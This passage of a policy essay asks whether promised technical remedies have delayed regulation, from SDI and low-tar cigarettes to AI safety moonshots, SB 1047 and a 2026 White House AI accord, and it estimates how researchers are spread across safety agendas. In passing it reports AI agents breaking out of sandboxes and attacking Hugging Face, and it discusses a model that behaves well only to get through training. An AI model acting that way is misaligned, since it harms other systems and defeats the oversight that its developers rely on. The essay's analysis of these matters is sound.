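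Historians also disagree about whether SDI hindered arms control. Henriksen, in *The Legacy of Reykjavik*, argues that it kept the Soviet Union negotiating, and that Reagan was right to preserve a defence against future dictators with missiles. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, disagrees, drawing on the papers of a Soviet official. He finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI. Soviet leaders saw the programme as an obstacle to cuts they already wanted, and their defence industry used it to win approval in 1985 for a large package of its own projects.

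By Podvig's account, SDI became less of an obstacle to a treaty when Soviet engineers found cheap ways to defeat the proposed defences. One plan was to give a missile several second stages, so that it would become many targets soon after launch. In 1987 this work made the leadership confident enough to stop insisting on limits to SDI, although the Soviet Union never deployed the countermeasures in that plan. The value of the delayed treaty is also disputed. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the American approach to START served to support the country's military primacy.

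### Filters and low-tar cigarettes

In the early 1950s, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette companies began to market filters as protection. By 1960 about half the cigarettes sold in the country had filters. In a 1954 newspaper advertisement the companies also promised to pay for research into smoking and health. Later they sold brands with less tar, which they called "light" or "mild".

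Smokers had to decide whether to quit, and governments had to decide how strictly to regulate cigarettes. Federal agencies, as well as the tobacco companies, offered a safer cigarette as the answer. In 1966 the US Public Health Service stated that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. The Federal Trade Commission began measuring tar and nicotine by machine in 1967, and the National Cancer Institute spent about a decade trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette with help from industry scientists.

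The machine used to measure tar in cigarettes took a fixed puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Manufacturers could lower the reading by putting tiny holes in the filter to dilute the smoke, but smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine drew harder, smoked more, or covered the holes with their fingers or lips. Average measured tar fell by about two-thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s. In a 2001 monograph, the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not show any benefit to public health from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. It also found that many smokers had switched to low-tar brands instead of quitting.

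Those smokers put off a decision that could have saved their lives. The effect on legislation is harder to establish. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress granted that power in 2009, in a law that also banned descriptions such as "light". Tobacco was important to several states' economies, and the companies had powerful allies in Congress. That might have been enough to delay the law even without the promise of a safer cigarette.

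People also disagree about who was deceived and who was merely mistaken. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that tobacco companies had marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while knowing that smokers compensated. The officials who encouraged smokers to switch seem to have believed it would help. Some epidemiologists still think lower tar explains part of the fall in lung cancer among younger British men.

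### The partnership for efficient cars

In September 1993 President Bill Clinton and the heads of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Their main goal was a family car with up to three times the usual fuel efficiency, about 80 miles per gallon, without costing more or performing worse. They planned to have concept cars by 2000 and production prototypes by 2004.

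The alternative was to raise the legal standard, which since 1990 had required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon. Clinton had supported a figure of about 40 during his election campaign. Car makers opposed an increase, and the partnership let them and the administration say that research would achieve far more. In the 1996 through 2001 budgets, Congress forbade the Department of Transportation to raise the standard. It stayed at 27.5 for ordinary cars until the 2011 model year.

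The companies met the first deadline in 2000, when each showed a diesel-electric concept car that could travel roughly 70 to 80 miles on a gallon, but these cars would have been too expensive for ordinary families. In 2002, two years before the prototypes were due, the George W. Bush administration replaced the partnership with a programme to develop hydrogen fuel cells, which were even further from being ready to sell.

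It is doubtful that the partnership caused any delay. The Senate had blocked a large increase in the standard in 1990, three years before the partnership existed, and the later budget bans came from a Republican-majority Congress that disliked such rules. Petrol was also cheap. But some accounts credit the partnership with alarming Toyota, a competitor that was not a member, into speeding up its own hybrid car, the Prius, which went on sale in Japan in 1997.

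### Plastic recycling

In the late 1980s Americans worried that they were running out of places to bury their rubbish. Some local governments, including Minneapolis and St Paul, banned certain plastic packaging. The plastics industry responded by promoting recycling. It paid for advertisements and pilot schemes, and in 1988 its trade association introduced the numbered triangles that appear on plastic containers. The numbers identify the type of plastic, but many shoppers took them to mean that the container would be recycled.

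The bans would have reduced the industry's sales. In interviews that NPR and the television programme *Frontline* published in 2020, Larry Thomas, a former head of the trade association, said that people would worry less about the environment if they believed recycling was working. The United States recycled about 9 per cent of its plastic waste in 2018, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. The rate was about 29 per cent for the most common types of bottle, so the promise of recycling was partly true of bottles and badly misleading about plastic in general.

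In September 2024 California's attorney general sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it had deceived the public for decades about what recycling could achieve. The company answered that state officials had long known their recycling system was ineffective and had failed to fix it. Much of the disagreement is about what the companies knew. Some of recycling's failures had causes other than the companies' advertising, since new plastic is often cheaper than recycled plastic and China stopped accepting most foreign plastic waste in 2018. It is also uncertain how far bans on plastic would have spread without that advertising, because plastic packaging is cheap and convenient.

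### Rules that came before the technology

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, though no company was selling a car that met that standard. The industry had a poor record of acting voluntarily. In 1969 it had settled a case in which the Justice Department accused it of conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

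Car makers asked for more time. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused in 1972, but a federal court sent the decision back to him, and in 1973 he allowed an extra year and set interim limits. These were strict enough that most cars of the 1975 model year came with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Congress later postponed the full standards more than once, and the industry did not meet them for these two pollutants until the early 1980s. Despite the delays, the rule remained strict enough to bring the technology into use.

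The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, also set limits before industry had replacements ready. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The protocol committed its members to halving CFC production by the end of the century and provided for regular expert reviews. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would end production by 1996.

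The Montreal Protocol encouraged the development of substitutes for CFCs, but the prospect of substitutes also made the protocol easier to agree on. DuPont's substitutes cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted the cheaper product, so the company had a commercial reason to support a treaty. The outcome bore out Weinberg's warning about replacing one problem with another. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them.

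### What separates the cases

The table compares the six cases on who made the promise, whether anyone could check progress, and what limits applied while people waited.

| Case | Would those promising have borne the rule's cost? | Dated, checkable targets? | Did a rule hold in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Only in part | No | Yes, on defences; weaker limits on offensive weapons |
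| Low-tar cigarettes | Yes | For tar, not for health | Mostly warnings and advertising limits |
| Efficient cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, but frozen at the old level |
| Plastic recycling | Yes | Few with any force | Scattered local bans |
| Catalytic converters | Yes | Yes, set by law | Yes, with interim limits |
| CFC substitutes | Yes | Yes, set by treaty | Yes, and governments tightened it |

A promise from a company that would have to pay for the rule deserves suspicion, but self-interest doesn't separate the delays from the successes, since car makers and DuPont also stood to bear the cost of regulation. A sincere promise can also get in the way. Reagan wanted nuclear abolition at least as much as anyone in his government, but his attachment to SDI helped to prevent an agreement on it. A mathematician working on proofs of AI safety deserves less suspicion than a company that would have to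 obey an AI law, but her plan could still delay that law even if she is sincere.

Dated targets helped less than one might expect. The car partnership missed its clear targets, but the companies faced no consequences because a new administration replaced the programme with one that had later dates. The Clean Air Act's deadlines slipped too, but each postponement needed a public decision by an official or Congress, and limits still applied afterwards. The measure used for cigarettes was precise but misleading for decades. A target is useful only if it measures what people care about and missing it has consequences.

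The rule in force while a promised technology is being developed seems to matter most, provided it covers the danger itself. The ABM Treaty held throughout the 1980s, but it limited defences, while the pending decision was about the weapons those defences were supposed to stop. The standard for cars also held, but the industry already met it, so it put no pressure on anyone. In the two successful cases, the rules required more than companies were already doing, and continued to require it while the technology developed.

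Six cases are far too few to prove this, and people remember them because their outcomes were striking. Perhaps dozens of industries promised a technical remedy and delivered it, giving historians little reason to write about them. Rules made before the technology was ready have also failed. In 1990 California required that 2 per cent of the cars large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions, then dropped that requirement in 1996 because battery-powered cars were not ready. A fair test would start with a complete list of technical promises and of demanding rules, drawn up without regard to how they turned out.

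Even a complete list of cases would not show what governments would have done without the promises, though the timing of events helps a little. Opposition to stricter fuel standards was already strong enough to win in 1990, so the partnership probably gave politicians an excuse more than a reason. Reykjavik is the best evidence that a promise did direct harm, since the official record shows an agreement failing over whether SDI tests could leave the laboratory. But the record doesn't show that the generals, allies and senators who had not yet seen the agreement would have accepted it.

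## How future safety solutions are used in arguments over AI regulation

Nobody has published a record of AI policy discussions comparable to the official records of what Reagan and Gorbachev said to each other at Reykjavik, so the evidence is mostly what people said in public while arguing for or against a particular rule. Those statements at least show which safety solutions the speakers had in mind. If opponents of regulation were counting on something other than moonshots, the charge is wrong to single out moonshots.

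### Jets and house cats

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist in October 2023. Shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that year, he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he feared early rules would help big companies shut out competitors. He suggested that people could control future systems by building "moral character" into them. Gizmodo reports that he also compared regulating AI now to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

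He did not oppose all rules. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), given to a Senate committee a month earlier, he praised the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House and asked governments to agree on common standards. He made no promise there about the safety of future designs.

Elsewhere he has promised safety from a design he wants to build, "objective-driven" AI. A world model would predict the results of possible actions, and the system would choose actions that served its objective without crossing built-in guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a conference session, records his belief that such systems would be safe by construction. Like guaranteed safe AI, the design has a world model and something like a safety specification, but it has no verifier. Its safety would depend on the model being accurate and the guardrails covering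 every danger, with no proof of either.

LeCun thinks of this design as normal engineering, though a sceptic might call it a moonshot, since nobody has built such a system with human-level abilities. His argument relies less on the design than on his belief that the danger is distant. In posts on X in May 2024, which Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, he wrote that researchers should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He added that jets became safe through decades of careful work, without any "magical recipe for safety". He had also scoffed at the idea that anyone could solve alignment in four years.

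LeCun's comparison with jet airliners is fair as a point about research, since nobody in 1925 could have made one safe, but it is weaker as a point about law. The United States passed a law to license pilots and certify aircraft in 1926, long before jet airliners, and revised its rules as aircraft changed. According to Digital Watch's summary, LeCun himself credits regulation as well as engineering for safe flight. Engineers could also improve jets after early ones crashed, whereas people who want AI rules now fear a first failure that leaves no second attempt.

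*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues against the broader idea that safety will take care of itself. According to the post, people will pay for more safety as AI takes on critical jobs, but nobody can rely on this spending to come in time because institutions and markets adapt more slowly than AI is advancing.

By late 2026 LeCun was using the same arguments against calls for a slowdown. In September he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and presented his own approach as better (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling that summer's break-ins by AI agents "totally preventable" and blaming badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments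 meant to contain them. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that developers can adjust language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI development would be safer than building jets (Park, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026, in Korean). Better sandboxes and adjusted models are ordinary safety work that developers can do now.

### The 2023 debate over a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* for an online debate in September 2023, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Her case relies more on technical optimism than LeCun's does, and that optimism is based entirely on mainstream methods. She argued that training on human feedback had turned ungovernable language models into helpful assistants, and that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned than it was.

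Her main reason for optimism is what she calls the white box argument. Most children grow up reasonably kind even though their parents cannot see or edit the connections in their brains, whereas developers can read and change every number in a neural network. Training adjusts those numbers to produce behaviour that scores better, and she thinks it favours the simplest way of scoring well. It would therefore almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, which would add complexity without improving the score.

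The argument is weaker for a model that knows it is in training. If such a model behaves well to get through training, its hidden aim helps its score, so the pressure she describes would no longer remove that aim. Whether training produces such models is an empirical question, and she was writing when the strongest models were much less capable than today's.

She also expected researchers to use each well-tested generation of AI to help align the next, and a pause would interrupt that work. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, as she estimated, developers would have 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause. AI could then improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes.

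She had a low opinion of moonshots. She wrote that MIRI's theoretical programme had failed, that Stuart Russell's main research agenda had become mostly irrelevant, and that such work might even have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She feared that a pause would bring back speculation that nobody could test. So she opposed a pause partly because of moonshots' poor record, not because she had faith in them.

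In a note added to the essay, she explains that she would oppose a worldwide pause even if it were achievable, because the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. She could therefore keep her conclusion even if everything she says about alignment were refuted.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that nobody had a solution, since training on human feedback depends on people being able to judge what an AI does. It planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Researchers would train this first system with help from other AIs in judging difficult tasks, search its behaviour and internals for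 problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught them.

OpenAI's plan had a moonshot's goal, but it relied on mainstream methods to get started and on AI to do most of the research. The company called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it was optimistic, though success was uncertain. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in an interview that he did not know how to align a vastly smarter system. He hoped to align only the next generation, an easier problem.

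To show that it was serious, OpenAI committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to its superalignment team, over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount would not grow with the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, an average of 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by the fourth year, the team's share would be 1 per cent.

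Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed about half a dozen people anonymously, who said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. One said managers never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent or when it was due. Leaders repeatedly refused requests for extra chips. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by promising to keep raising their safety work to match the stakes. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on testing current models and less on theory about future ones.

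After that, people had less reason to take comfort from the pledge. But when OpenAI announced it, the company did not oppose any law, and it said that managing the risks would require new institutions for governance. No official seems to have cited the pledge as a reason to reject a rule. OpenAI opposed a Californian AI bill in August 2024, but by then the team had been disbanded, and the company argued that such rules should be federal.

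### SB 1047 and the immature science

The Californian bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, required developers to assess the models' risks before release, and protected whistleblowers, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Developers also had to be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

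Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, objected that California's Senate Bill 1047 could make developers liable if somebody used their model to cause, for example, $500 million in damage. In *Blenders versus bombs* (Ng, 2024), he called preventing this "practically impossible" for any AI builder. He wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as those in medicine, rather than the underlying technology. In *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* (2024), he wrote that he would also welcome more spending on adversarial testing and other safety research. In *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) asked for regulation "grounded in evidence".

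These critics argued that nobody knew enough to meet the bill's requirements or to write better ones, not that a safety solution was on its way. Supporters could cite the same ignorance in favor of the bill, because they wanted to regulate developers who cannot tell whether their products will help cause a disaster. The two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk in the meantime. Ng's objection was strongest against early drafts, which demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Legislators later changed this to "reasonable care", which requires precautions but no guarantee.

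Other objections had little to do with the state of safety science. LeCun expected the bill to destroy open-source AI and warned that start-ups would "just die" without it. The Nation (2024) quotes him but dismisses such claims as hyperbole. The investment firm a16z and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill, and a16z's letter predicted damage to investment and small businesses (Fortune, 2024). More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that their letter cited risks such as easier access to biological weapons.

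In his veto message, Newsom called AI a technology "still in its infancy". He also wrote that the bill itself could give the public "a false sense of security" because it applied only to the largest models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If the argument that the science was immature had any effect, it helped delay the law by a year and weaken it.

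### Unsolved safety as a reason for rules

Three weeks after OpenAI's pledge, Stuart Russell told a Senate subcommittee that AI with general human abilities could cause catastrophe, including extinction. He proposed basic safety requirements and wanted companies that violated them to lose the right to sell their systems (Russell, 2023).

That October, Max Tegmark gave senators a stronger version in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). He proposed that highly capable systems should need independent audits and a licence, and that developers should have to prove their systems were suitable. Uncontrollable AI would not be licensed until adequate protections existed. He said America should aim for systems that are "provably safe and controllable", and that this would be impossible without robust regulation. Provable safety has rarely been presented to legislators,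 and Tegmark used it here to argue for a law.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely, as well as public support. OpenAI set itself a similar test in 2023, when it wrote that solving alignment would include convincing researchers that it had done so. But OpenAI planned to keep developing AI during its four years of research, whereas the ban would make companies wait. A ban of this kind would also raise the stakes of any claim to have solved alignment, since a premature scientific consensus could help end it.

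By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was also citing unsolved safety problems as a reason to slow AI development. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies could otherwise lose control of their systems. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic employs many mainstream alignment researchers, so hope in their work had not stopped him from asking for more time. A company near the front of the race may also benefit when everybody slows down, which is a reason to examine the details of his proposal.

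### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor would check that these controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the results. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

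In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The optimism was partly deliberate. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

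The officials who preferred this to a statute gave reasons that had little to do with future research. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that kept competitors out, and said he would enforce existing laws strictly. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini reports.

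The accord does depend on technical safety in another way, because it assumes that companies can already monitor whether their models are aligned. That assumption concerns mainstream work and is only as sound as the tests. Much apparently remained to be set up after the signing. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a later meeting with officials the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, four months after signing.

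It is too early to say whether the accord delays a law. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, in which case the accord would be a first step toward a law. For now it resembles the American fuel standard of the 1990s, which put no new legal pressure on anyone while research continued.

### What people were counting on

| Who and when | Safety work cited | Kind | Use in the argument |
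|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 to 2026 | Built-in guardrails, safety standards, careful engineering | An unproven design of his own, otherwise mainstream | Against rules on research and against a slowdown |
| Belrose, 2023 | Human feedback, and AI help in overseeing AI | Mainstream | Against a pause |
| OpenAI, 2023 | An automated alignment researcher | AI automating the research | No rule opposed |
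| Tegmark, 2023 | Provably safe systems | Moonshot | For licensing |
| Ng, 2024 | Adversarial testing and safety research | Mainstream | Suggested in place of SB 1047 |
| Baroness Lloyd, January 2026 | Model testing and a £15 million alignment fund | Mainstream | Part of her reply to a call for a moratorium |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Monitoring and audits | Mainstream | Adopted without binding rules |

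Provable safety appears once in the list, in support of regulation, and brain emulation does not appear. No minister or legislator seems to have cited either as a reason to delay regulation. Most of the technical reassurance offered in these disputes came from mainstream work, which fits the critics' account of where false reassurance would do the most damage. The list is short and covers mainly prominent speakers in two countries, so a junior official somewhere may well have made the argument critics describe.

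### From a quotation to a cause

Even the mainstream cases show only what people said. A politician who has already decided against a rule will look for a respectable reason to give, and promising research is a convenient one.

A minister's public mention of safety research proves little about why they rejected a rule. Suppose 100 ministers reject a rule, 10 of them because they expect research to solve the problem. Nine of those 10 mention the research in public, and so do 54 of the other 90, because it sounds responsible. Of the 63 ministers who cite research, only 9, or about 14 per cent, rejected the rule because of it, compared with 10 per cent of all 100 ministers.

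A document written before the decision would be better evidence. Suppose an adviser's note recommended waiting for the research in 5 of the 10 genuine cases and in 4 or 5 of the other 90. Research would then be the reason in about half of the cases with such a note. Ministers have little reason to mention every influence on them, so their silence about provable safety is only weak evidence that it didn't influence them.

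Some influences on legislation never appear in public debate. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relies mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, traces the bill partly to a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator after planning her pitch on the way to his office. A similar conversation could help stop a bill without appearing in the legislative record.

If the Superalignment pledge had been holding back regulation, support for rules should have risen among its former believers after the team collapsed in May 2024. Researchers could look for that rise in votes and speeches, though SB 1047 was moving through the legislature at the same time and would confuse the comparison. They could also run an experiment in which legislative staff receive briefings on an AI bill that differ only in what they say about a promising safety programme. Some would leave the programme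 out, some would describe it in a paragraph, and some would add its odds of success. Comparing the staff's advice would show whether the paragraph changed it and whether stating the odds reduced the effect.

Baker Botts expects the FTC's investigation of several AI companies to compel executives to testify and the companies to produce records. If the records include what the companies told officials about their safety research, they could show whether anybody promised a solution in order to avoid a rule. The records may be produced before a federal task force on AI reports on the technology's risks and opportunities. That report is due in early February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

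## Whether moonshots take researchers from better work

Even if moonshots have had little visible effect on AI legislation, they could still do harm by occupying people who would have achieved more elsewhere. How much harm they do this way depends largely on how easily researchers can move between agendas. An engineer who trains language models could probably move from provable safety to model testing within weeks, but a mathematician who has spent ten years on category theory probably couldn't, and might not want to.

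### What fifty researchers would otherwise do

In the earlier example, 50 people could either strengthen mainstream work or staff a moonshot, and choosing the moonshot cost 0.5 points in the chance of safety. That assumed all 50 could do either job equally well. Suppose instead that without the moonshot only 40 per cent of them would do mainstream work, at half the usual productivity, while the other 30 people would go back to universities or take jobs in finance. Mainstream work then loses the equivalent of 10 researchers, which costs

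0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 points.

The moonshot still adds 1.4 points, so its advantage grows from 0.9 points to 1.3. It now breaks even at a 0.14 per cent chance of success instead of 0.7 per cent, and its advantage would disappear only if talk of it made a pause at least 6.5 points less likely. The change also matters to people who think mainstream work is far from diminishing returns. If 50 ordinary recruits would add 1.5 points, the moonshot was the worse choice in the original example. But if it takes the equivalent of only 10 of them, mainstream work loses about 0.3 points and the moonshot is the better choice.

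The figures of 40 per cent and one half are invented. Nobody seems to have asked moonshot researchers what they would do if their funding ended, although a short survey could find out.

### How many people work on moonshots

A forum post from 2025 counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in other safety work, such as governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would pass 700 by the autumn of 2026. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

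Of the 620 technical staff counted at active organisations, 14, or about 2 per cent, work on moonshots (agent foundations, other theory, provably safe AI and brain-like AI). This understates the number working on provably safe AI, because the list counts ARIA as one person and leaves out the teams its programme funds.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field into about 70 agendas and estimates how many people work on most of them.

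| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by training on their outputs) | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering of models' internals | 100–200 |
| Tests of what models can do | over 100 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| "Scientist AI", which would predict and explain but not act | 1–10 |
| AI safety based on the brain's social instincts | 1–5 |
| A theory of learning for both humans and AI | 4 |
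| Eight theoretical agendas, such as the study of how AI forms concepts | 14–73 |

If everything from guaranteed safe AI downwards counts as a moonshot, about 30 to 190 people work on moonshots. This definition is generous, since some of the theory has modest aims. All the agendas with an estimate total roughly 1,600 to 3,400 people, so the moonshots' share is about 2 to 6 per cent. Combining the highest figures for moonshots with the lowest for everything else would raise the share to 11 per cent.

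These sums are rough. People who work on several agendas appear more than once, Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader found invented paper titles in one section. The review has no figure for agent foundations and no entry for brain emulation, whose few hundred specialists work mainly in neuroscience.

The charge may have been fairer when the field was smaller. When it had about 300 researchers, one writer complained in a forum essay that many were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Today the largest groups do empirical work, much of it on language models. If every moonshot researcher moved into mainstream work and was fully productive there, mainstream work would grow by 2 to 6 per cent, equal to one to four months of growth at the present rate. If 40 per cent of them moved and were half as productive, the gain would equal one to three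 weeks of growth.

### The cost of changing subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how reluctant scientists are to change topics. He used data from 2002 to 2009 on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds projects that scientists propose and also invites applications on topics it chooses. These targeted grants typically provided $2 million to $3 million over four years, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. Myers measured how closely each applicant's earlier work matched the aims of a targeted call, then estimated how much extra money would attract scientists whose work matched less well.

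Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an early draft of a study on how much funding it takes to change the direction of scientists' work. The draft estimated that a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The study's published summary gives no figure but still describes the switching costs as large.

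To isolate the effect of winning a grant, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. According to his own account, LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the winners published more and their work moved closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

There is also evidence that researchers are less likely to write a highly cited paper when they move far from their earlier work. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. It scored each paper from zero, if it cited the same mix of journals as its author had cited before, to one, if there was no overlap. About 7 per cent of the papers with the smallest shifts were among the most cited 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per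 cent of those with the largest shifts. Researchers who moved further also found it harder to publish.

The pattern held across fields and career stages, and the penalty has grown over time. The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful check because it gave scientists from many fields a reason to change topics at once. Covid-19 papers were generally cited more, but Nature Asia (2025) reports that their impact fell markedly the further their authors had moved from their original fields.

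A hit rate of 2 per cent, against an average of 5, suggests it is reasonable to assume half the usual productivity for a mathematician who starts testing chatbots. Citations are a crude measure, though, and other researchers may cite newcomers less because they don't know them. The penalty also applies to moonshots. A mathematician who joins a provable safety project changes subject too, though less drastically because she still writes proofs. An estimate that the moonshot has a 2 per cent chance of success should already allow for the mistakes of people new to the field.

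Both studies are mainly about established academics. AI safety is a young field, and some of its researchers move easily between its areas. Arb Research lists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate under both guaranteed safe AI and the safety of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error. It also lists Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell under guaranteed safe AI, and both have written papers on the internals of language models. When people like these work on a moonshot, other safety work loses nearly the full value of that time, although they also show that a researcher can do both kinds of work at once.

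### People who would not otherwise have come

The time it takes to retrain also suggests that moonshots can bring new people into alignment. A mathematician who would need years to become useful at training models may already have the skills to start on a provable safety project. The same is true of a neuroscientist asked to map the circuits behind compassion. If such people would otherwise have stayed in their own disciplines, hiring them for a moonshot takes no one from other alignment work, though it does take them from mathematics and neuroscience. A funder who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will probably accept that loss.

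Myers also found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because the scientists who apply for them are more productive. If that is true of moonshots, a call for proofs of AI safety might attract better mathematicians than a general call for alignment research would.

Some of these recruits may later move into mainstream work. If 10 of the 30 people who would otherwise have stayed outside the field eventually took mainstream jobs at half the usual productivity, they would add the equivalent of five researchers and halve the loss to 0.05 points. But the scientists in the NIH study moved back towards their old subjects within a few years, and moonshot recruits could do the same. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so where its mathematicians are working in 2030 would be a good test of which happens.

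### Mentors, first jobs and grant-makers

Critics can accept these headcounts and reply that some researchers matter much more than others. In interviews, many leaders of AI safety organisations described a surplus of talented newcomers and a shortage of senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few others, so money alone doesn't solve the problem. When a moonshot hires a senior researcher, mainstream work loses both her research and the newcomers she would have trained.

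Critics can also argue that researchers' low fungibility is partly a result of working on moonshots. A new graduate can easily go into either moonshot or mainstream work. After five years on agent foundations, she would be worse at mainstream work, so anyone surveying researchers at that point would conclude that her moonshot had taken nothing from it, even though mainstream work lost a capable researcher when she chose her first job.

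The table puts these replies into the example, where each ordinary mainstream researcher adds 0.01 points.

| What would happen without the moonshot | Mainstream researchers lost | Points lost | Moonshot breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 50 do mainstream work at half productivity | 10 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
| 25 new graduates do it at full productivity, and 40% of the rest at half | 30 | 0.3 | 0.43% |
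| Five senior people do it and each supervise four newcomers, and 40% of the rest do it at half productivity | 34 | 0.34 | 0.49% |
| All 50 do it at full productivity | 50 | 0.5 | 0.71% |
| All 50 do it, and five of them each supervise four newcomers | 70 | 0.7 | 1% |

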